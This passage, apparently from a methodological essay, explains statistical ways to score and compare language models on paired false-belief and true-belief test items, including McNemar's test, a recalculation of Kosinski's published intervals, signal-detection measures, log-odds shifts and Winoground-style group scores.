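Model A has a joint score of 75% and model B 68%. If the researcher treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, the 7-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

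McNemar's test ignores the 128 pairs that both models pass and the 42 that both fail, since they don't favour either model. Of the remaining 30 pairs, A passed 22 and B passed 8, whereas equally good models would tend to divide them evenly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares models on pairs of sentences, gives the usual formula:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*)

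Here *b* is the number of pairs that only one model passes, and *c* is the number that only the other passes. With *b* = 22 and *c* = 8, the result is 13²/30, or 5.6. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the same 7-point gap is now significant.

Card and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the power of this test depends on how often the models agree. In the earlier example, the models with joint scores of 72.25% and 81% needed 364 pairs each. If both models answer the same pairs and only one of them passes on 15% of those pairs, about 152 pairs are enough. If their successes are unrelated, using the same pairs doesn't reduce the number needed.

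McNemar's test works only on results that are either right or wrong, so it suits the joint score but not mean accuracy, which can give a pair half credit. For mean accuracy, Miller's method subtracts one model's score from the other's on each pair and calculates the standard error of those differences. Applying McNemar's test to the single items would again treat the two halves of a pair as independent. Both methods need an adjustment when several pairs come from the same story.

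Readers can't run either test from published totals, because they need to know which pairs each model passed. The Ukrainian study published all 19 models' scores on every pair, so anyone can make these comparisons.

The lack of such data matters for the BigToM results in *Jev-ToM*. If the answers were independent, Jev's lead of about 6 points over GPT-3.5 on the belief questions would be about two standard errors, just enough for significance. But each scenario supplied eight questions, and if answers within a scenario were as closely correlated as in MGSM, the lead would be only slightly more than one standard error. A paired comparison might make it significant again if the two models tended to get the same questions wrong.

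### Recalculating Kosinski's intervals

The number of observations also affects the published interval for GPT-4's score. In the February 2024 preprint of his study, Kosinski reports a score of 75% for GPT-4, with a 95% interval from 66% to 84%. That interval fits a sample of 80, but the study scored 40 tasks, each as solved or not solved.

The preprint also compares GPT-4's 90% success rate on unexpected-contents tasks with its 60% on moved-object tasks, and reports a chi-square of 8.07. This statistic measures how far the counts are from what equal success rates would produce, and the 5% threshold is again 3.84. There were 20 tasks of each type, so GPT-4 solved 18 unexpected-contents tasks and 12 moved-object tasks. But 8.07 is the chi-square for 36 out of 40 and 24 out of 40, with the standard correction for small samples.

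| | Published | Recalculated with 80 observations | Recalculated with 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for 75%, simple formula | 66% to 84% | 66% to 84% | 62% to 88% |
| 95% interval for 75%, Wilson | Not given | 65% to 83% | 60% to 86% |
| Chi-square for 90% against 60%, corrected | 8.07 | 8.07 | 3.33 |
| Chi-square for 90% against 60%, uncorrected | Not given | 9.60 | 4.80 |

The preprint's other intervals and chi-squares also fit 80 observations, so this isn't a single misprint. The calculation may have counted the original and reversed halves of each task separately, which would give 80. But the model earned credit for a task only if it got both halves right, so the halves weren't scored separately.

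The abstract of Kosinski's *PNAS* version, published later in 2024, also gives 40 tasks and 75%, but no interval or chi-square. The recalculation therefore applies to the preprint's statistics and doesn't affect the scores.

With 40 tasks, the evidence that moved objects were harder for GPT-4 becomes borderline. The corrected chi-square of 3.33 is below the significance threshold, and the uncorrected 4.80 is above it. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation behind both, gives a 6.5% probability of a gap at least this unusual if the two types were equally hard. GPT-4 may well have been worse at moved objects, but 20 tasks of each type are too few to be confident.

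GPT-4 solved 30 tasks and GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 8. This difference is statistically significant whichever tasks each model solved. In the case least favourable to GPT-4, all 8 of the older model's successes were on tasks that GPT-4 failed. McNemar's test would then compare 30 with 8 and give a chi-square of 11.6, far above the significance threshold.

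## What other scores can be computed from the same pairs?

Researchers can calculate several scores from a respondent's answers to both items in every pair. To see how the scores differ, suppose three respondents each answer 100 pairs about moved objects and get 150 of the 200 items right, for a mean accuracy of 75%.

- The **biased respondent** understands 50 scenarios. In the other 50, it names the object's original place in both stories.
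- The **guesser** also understands 50 scenarios, and tosses a coin for each item in the rest.
- The **muddler** understands 75 scenarios and gets both stories backwards in the other 25, perhaps because it has mixed up the two characters.

### The four-cell table

| Respondent | Both right | Only false belief right | Only true belief right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
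| Guesser | 62 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Muddler | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

These four counts distinguish all three respondents. They don't show how confident each answer was, which scenarios led to errors, or whether an answer counted as wrong was just unusable. The next table gives the scores that can be computed from the counts.

| Score | Biased | Guesser | Muddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief accuracy (FB) | 100% | 75% | 75% |
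| True-belief accuracy (TB) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Mean accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| TB + FB − 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Joint score | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.58 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

The joint score also differs between the three, but on its own it doesn't show why. A joint score of 50% could come from a strong bias or from failing both items in half of the scenarios.

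### TB + FB − 1

This score equals the joint score minus the double failures, the pairs in which both answers are wrong. It therefore averages zero for any respondent that ignores what the character saw, however strongly that respondent prefers one place.

If a respondent understands some share of the scenarios and ignores the story in the rest, TB + FB − 1 equals the share it understands. This score is correct for the biased respondent and the guesser, but too low for the muddler, because the 25 pairs the muddler reversed cancel out 25 of the 75 it understood.

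The score is twice the mean accuracy minus 100%, so respondents with the same mean accuracy get the same score. It is more useful for checking whether a respondent beats guessing. On BigToM's backward-belief questions, for instance, LLaMA-65B scored 9%, only 1.5 standard errors above zero, although its joint score of 40% looked well above chance.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a preference for one response. Psychologists use it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. For belief pairs, it assumes that each story gives the respondent some amount of evidence that the character missed the change, and that the respondent names the original place if the evidence exceeds a threshold.

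The hit rate, *H*, is how often the respondent names the original place in false-belief stories, which is its false-belief accuracy. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often it does so in true-belief stories, which is 100% minus its true-belief accuracy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

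The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(75%) is 0.67. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence in the two kinds of story. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Here a negative *c* means that the respondent readily names the original place.

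Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this with a test of whether models call an external tool only when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

The biased respondent's hit rate is 100%, which would make *d′* infinite, so researchers usually adjust such rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. This turns 100 out of 100 into 99.5% and gives the 2.58 in the table. With 1,000 pairs and the same percentages, *d′* would be 3.29, because it depends partly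 on the size of the test.

Ceiling scores can also keep *d′* and *c* from separating sensitivity from bias. In the experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model recognised nearly all the word pairs it had generated itself, so differences in *d′* came only from false alarms. The same would happen with models that get every false-belief item right.

The biased respondent has nearly twice the *d′* of the other two because signal detection theory assumes that its bias masks an ability. The theory predicts that the respondent would get about 90% of each half right if its threshold were moved to the midpoint. That prediction is wrong for a respondent who ignores half of the stories. TB + FB − 1 fits that respondent better because it treats each scenario as either understood or guessed.

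The choice of score matters for real models too. The table shows both scores for OLMo 2, computed from the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found with the two wordings of the final sentence.

| OLMo 2 model | Wording | FB | TB | TB + FB − 1 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | thinks | 94% | 19% | 13% | 0.68 | −1.22 |
| 13 billion | goes to get | 54% | 90% | 44% | 1.38 | 0.59 |
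| 32 billion | thinks | 98% | 35% | 33% | 1.67 | −1.22 |
| 32 billion | goes to get | 83% | 75% | 58% | 1.63 | −0.14 |

Measured by *d′*, the 32-billion-parameter model distinguishes the stories equally well with either wording, and "thinks" only biases its answers. Measured by TB + FB − 1, its ability to distinguish them falls by almost half with "thinks". The 13-billion-parameter model seems to distinguish the stories less well with "thinks" on both measures, but each accuracy comes from only 48 items, and the difference in *d′* is about 1.5 standard errors.

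The criterion, *c*, also combines every kind of bias into one number. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "No" meant that the model should act, they found that the bias in four of 16 models had mostly been a preference for the word "No". In a belief pair, a negative *c* could come from assuming that people are mistaken or from favouring the place mentioned first. To separate these, a researcher has to vary the order in which the story mentions the places.

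Bias alone can't make *d′* negative, though. A negative value means the respondent tends to get the stories backwards. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, often found this pattern when language models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text, even though the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well.

### The change in log-odds

A researcher who can read the probabilities behind a model's answers can learn more from split pairs. The log-odds of the original place are

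*L* = log(probability of the original place ÷ probability of the new place)

The score for a pair is *L* in the false-belief story minus *L* in the true-belief story. Suppose a model gives the basket a probability of 90% in the false-belief story, where Sally misses the move, and 60% in the true-belief story, where she watches it. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which differ by a factor of 6, so the pair's score is log 6, or 1.79 with natural logarithms. The model earns no credit on the joint score because it answers "basket" both times, even though what Sally saw evidently affected its probabilities.

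A preference for the basket doesn't affect this score if it multiplies the odds by the same factor in both stories. The shift is always positive when both answers in a pair are right and always negative when both are wrong, but it can have either sign when only one is right. The share of pairs with a positive shift therefore lies between the joint score and 100% minus the share of pairs with both answers wrong. For GPT-4's backward-belief answers, that range is 40% to 99%.

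The biased respondent could have a positive shift in only 50 pairs or in all 100, and its right and wrong answers would be the same in both cases. It would have 50 if its probabilities in the other pairs don't depend on what the character saw, and 100 if those probabilities move in the right direction without changing the answer. The guesser and the muddler would each have about 75 positive shifts, but the muddler's 25 negative shifts would probably be large, while the guesser's would be close to zero.

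The shift doesn't show what the model would answer, and a few very confident pairs can dominate its average. The shift also depends on measuring the probabilities correctly. A model may process a word such as "toolbox" in several pieces, so Trott and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the pieces. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for the chance that a word is only the beginning of a longer one.

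### Regression

Regression estimates the average shift while allowing for the wording and for differences between scenarios. A simple version is

*L* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × belief + *b*₂ × wording + *u* + *v* × belief

Here "belief" is 1 for a false-belief story and 0 for a true-belief story. The coefficient *b*₁ is the average shift between the two, and *b*₀ is the baseline preference for the original place. The random effects *u* and *v* vary by scenario, to allow for stories in which the model strongly favours one place and stories in which belief matters more or less than usual.

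Trott and colleagues used a regression of this kind, which also included the order of the places, to decide which of their 41 models were sensitive to belief. They fitted it with and without the belief coefficient, tested whether the coefficient significantly improved the fit, and adjusted for running 41 tests. Because they let the effect of belief vary by scenario, a strong effect in two or three scenarios wouldn't easily count as a general one.

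The belief coefficient's meaning depends on what the regression predicts. If it predicts whether the model names the original place, the coefficient measures sensitivity. Kouwenhoven and colleagues predicted whether the answer was correct, so their coefficient shows which half of the pair is easier, and so measures bias. They included a random effect for model family but not for scenario, so the regression doesn't allow for some stories being harder than others.

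When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a plain logistic regression gives the guesser and the muddler the same belief coefficient, 2.2. The muddler's effect varies more between scenarios, but two answers per scenario provide little data for estimating that variation. The Trott battery suits this method much better because it has 16 versions of each story.

### Gating on comprehension questions

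Researchers can also use gating, counting a belief answer only if the respondent passes comprehension questions, such as the reality and memory questions in the Sally-Anne task. They can leave the other answers out of the total (the lenient rule) or count them as failures (the strict rule). If the muddler fails the comprehension questions in the 25 scenarios it mixed up, it scores 100% under the lenient rule and 75% under the strict one.

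Comprehension questions identify respondents who haven't followed the story, but gating on them doesn't remove a biased respondent, which gives the same answer whatever the character saw. If that respondent knows where the marble was and is, it passes every comprehension question and keeps its 100% on false belief. The joint score withholds credit from it.

Researchers can also exclude respondents who do poorly on true-belief items. Hou and colleagues did a second comparison using only the 49 of 54 models that got at least half of the true-belief items right. The average gap between models and people on false belief fell from 21 to 15 percentage points. But their true-belief items leave the character's object in its original place, so a model that always names that place would pass.

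A strict gate can discard a lot of data, since those models answered only 29.6% of the check questions correctly. It also selects for easier items or more able test-takers, much as BigToM's score would if read as a conditional share. The dispute between Fabricius and Rakoczy over which children to include was partly about this kind of gate.

### Contrast sets and Winoground

Researchers outside theory of mind have adopted similar scoring rules. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend testing a model on sets of small variations of the same example. The model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which all its answers are right. In one pair, the first question is which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and the second is which has fewer. As with a belief pair, a model that always gives the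 same answer fails, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time.

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) compares a joint score with the joint scores possible at the same accuracy. It considers every way of distributing the same number of correct answers over the items. Relative consistency is the share of these arrangements with a joint score no higher than the observed one.

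When 150 correct answers are arranged at random across 100 pairs, an average of 56 pairs have both answers right. The biased respondent has 50 such pairs, the lowest possible number, so its relative consistency is about 0.03%. The guesser and the muddler are both above 99.9%. Relative consistency detects the bias but can't distinguish the guesser from the muddler, because any respondent who finds some scenarios harder than others will score high. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that they assume all items are equally difficult.

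In *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), each of 400 examples has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each caption fits each image, and the researchers calculate three results:

- The text score requires each image to fit its own caption better than the other one.
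- The image score requires each caption to fit its own image better than the other one.
- The group score requires both.

A model that assigns random fit scores passes the text score and the image score a quarter of the time each. It passes the group score a sixth of the time, because the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four fit scores, and there are six equally likely ways to choose the top two.

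The text score is the closest equivalent of the joint score. The group score also compares images, but the equivalent comparison between stories makes no difference for belief pairs with two answer options. If the basket is more likely than the box when Sally misses the move, and less likely than the box when she watches it, then the basket must be more likely in the false-belief story than in the true-belief story.

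### Do group scores understate what models can do?

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that the group score systematically underestimates models. They propose adding the fit scores for the two correct combinations and giving credit if the total exceeds that of the two wrong ones. With this score, GPT-4.1's result on Winoground rises from 69.75 to 91.38, and that of an older model, SigLIP-B16, rises from 10.25, which is below chance, to 67.

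Some of that increase comes from an easier test, since random scores pass it half the time. The model can also use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. Zhu and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 now exceeds the human score of 85.5, but the human score uses the stricter rule. The human participants also judged one image and one caption at a time, so matching would probably have raised their score too.

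Anudeep and Poddar (2026) break down the same kind of failure in *Where Compositionality Hides*. CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used image-and-text model, has a group score of 9% and a text score of 31%. They removed from each image the component that both captions share. This doesn't change which caption scores higher for each image, but the group score rose to exactly 31%. So 22 points of the group score's losses came from comparing fit scores between images, and the criticism of the group score is valid for those points.

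However, the model passes 64.5% of examples under the matching rule. In more than half of these, it still scores the wrong caption higher for one of the two images, but favors the right caption by a larger margin for the other. These examples are like the split pairs in a belief test, where the matching rule, applied to log-probabilities, credits exactly the pairs with a positive log-odds shift. Such a model has picked up some relevant information, but it may still answer wrongly when given only one of the two images or stories.

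### Choosing a score

Which score to use for ranking models depends on whether bias should count against them. The muddler ranks first by joint score, while the biased respondent ranks first by *d′*. The joint score is suited to comparing the answers users would receive. If the models' accuracies aren't at the ceiling, *d′* or the average log-odds shift is suited to comparing how much their answers depend on what the character saw.

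To **test for above-chance ability**, a researcher can compare TB + FB − 1 with zero. If the model's probabilities are available, the regression test or the share of positive shifts (where chance is 50%) is often better. On Winoground, CLIP's text score is about 2.8 standard errors above chance, while its score under the matching rule is 5.8 standard errors above.

The four-cell table is the best starting point for diagnosing errors. If most split pairs favour one answer, the model probably has a bias, and the log-odds can show whether the story affected its answers. If double failures are common, comprehension questions can help show whether the model lost track of the story, and someone should also check the answer key.
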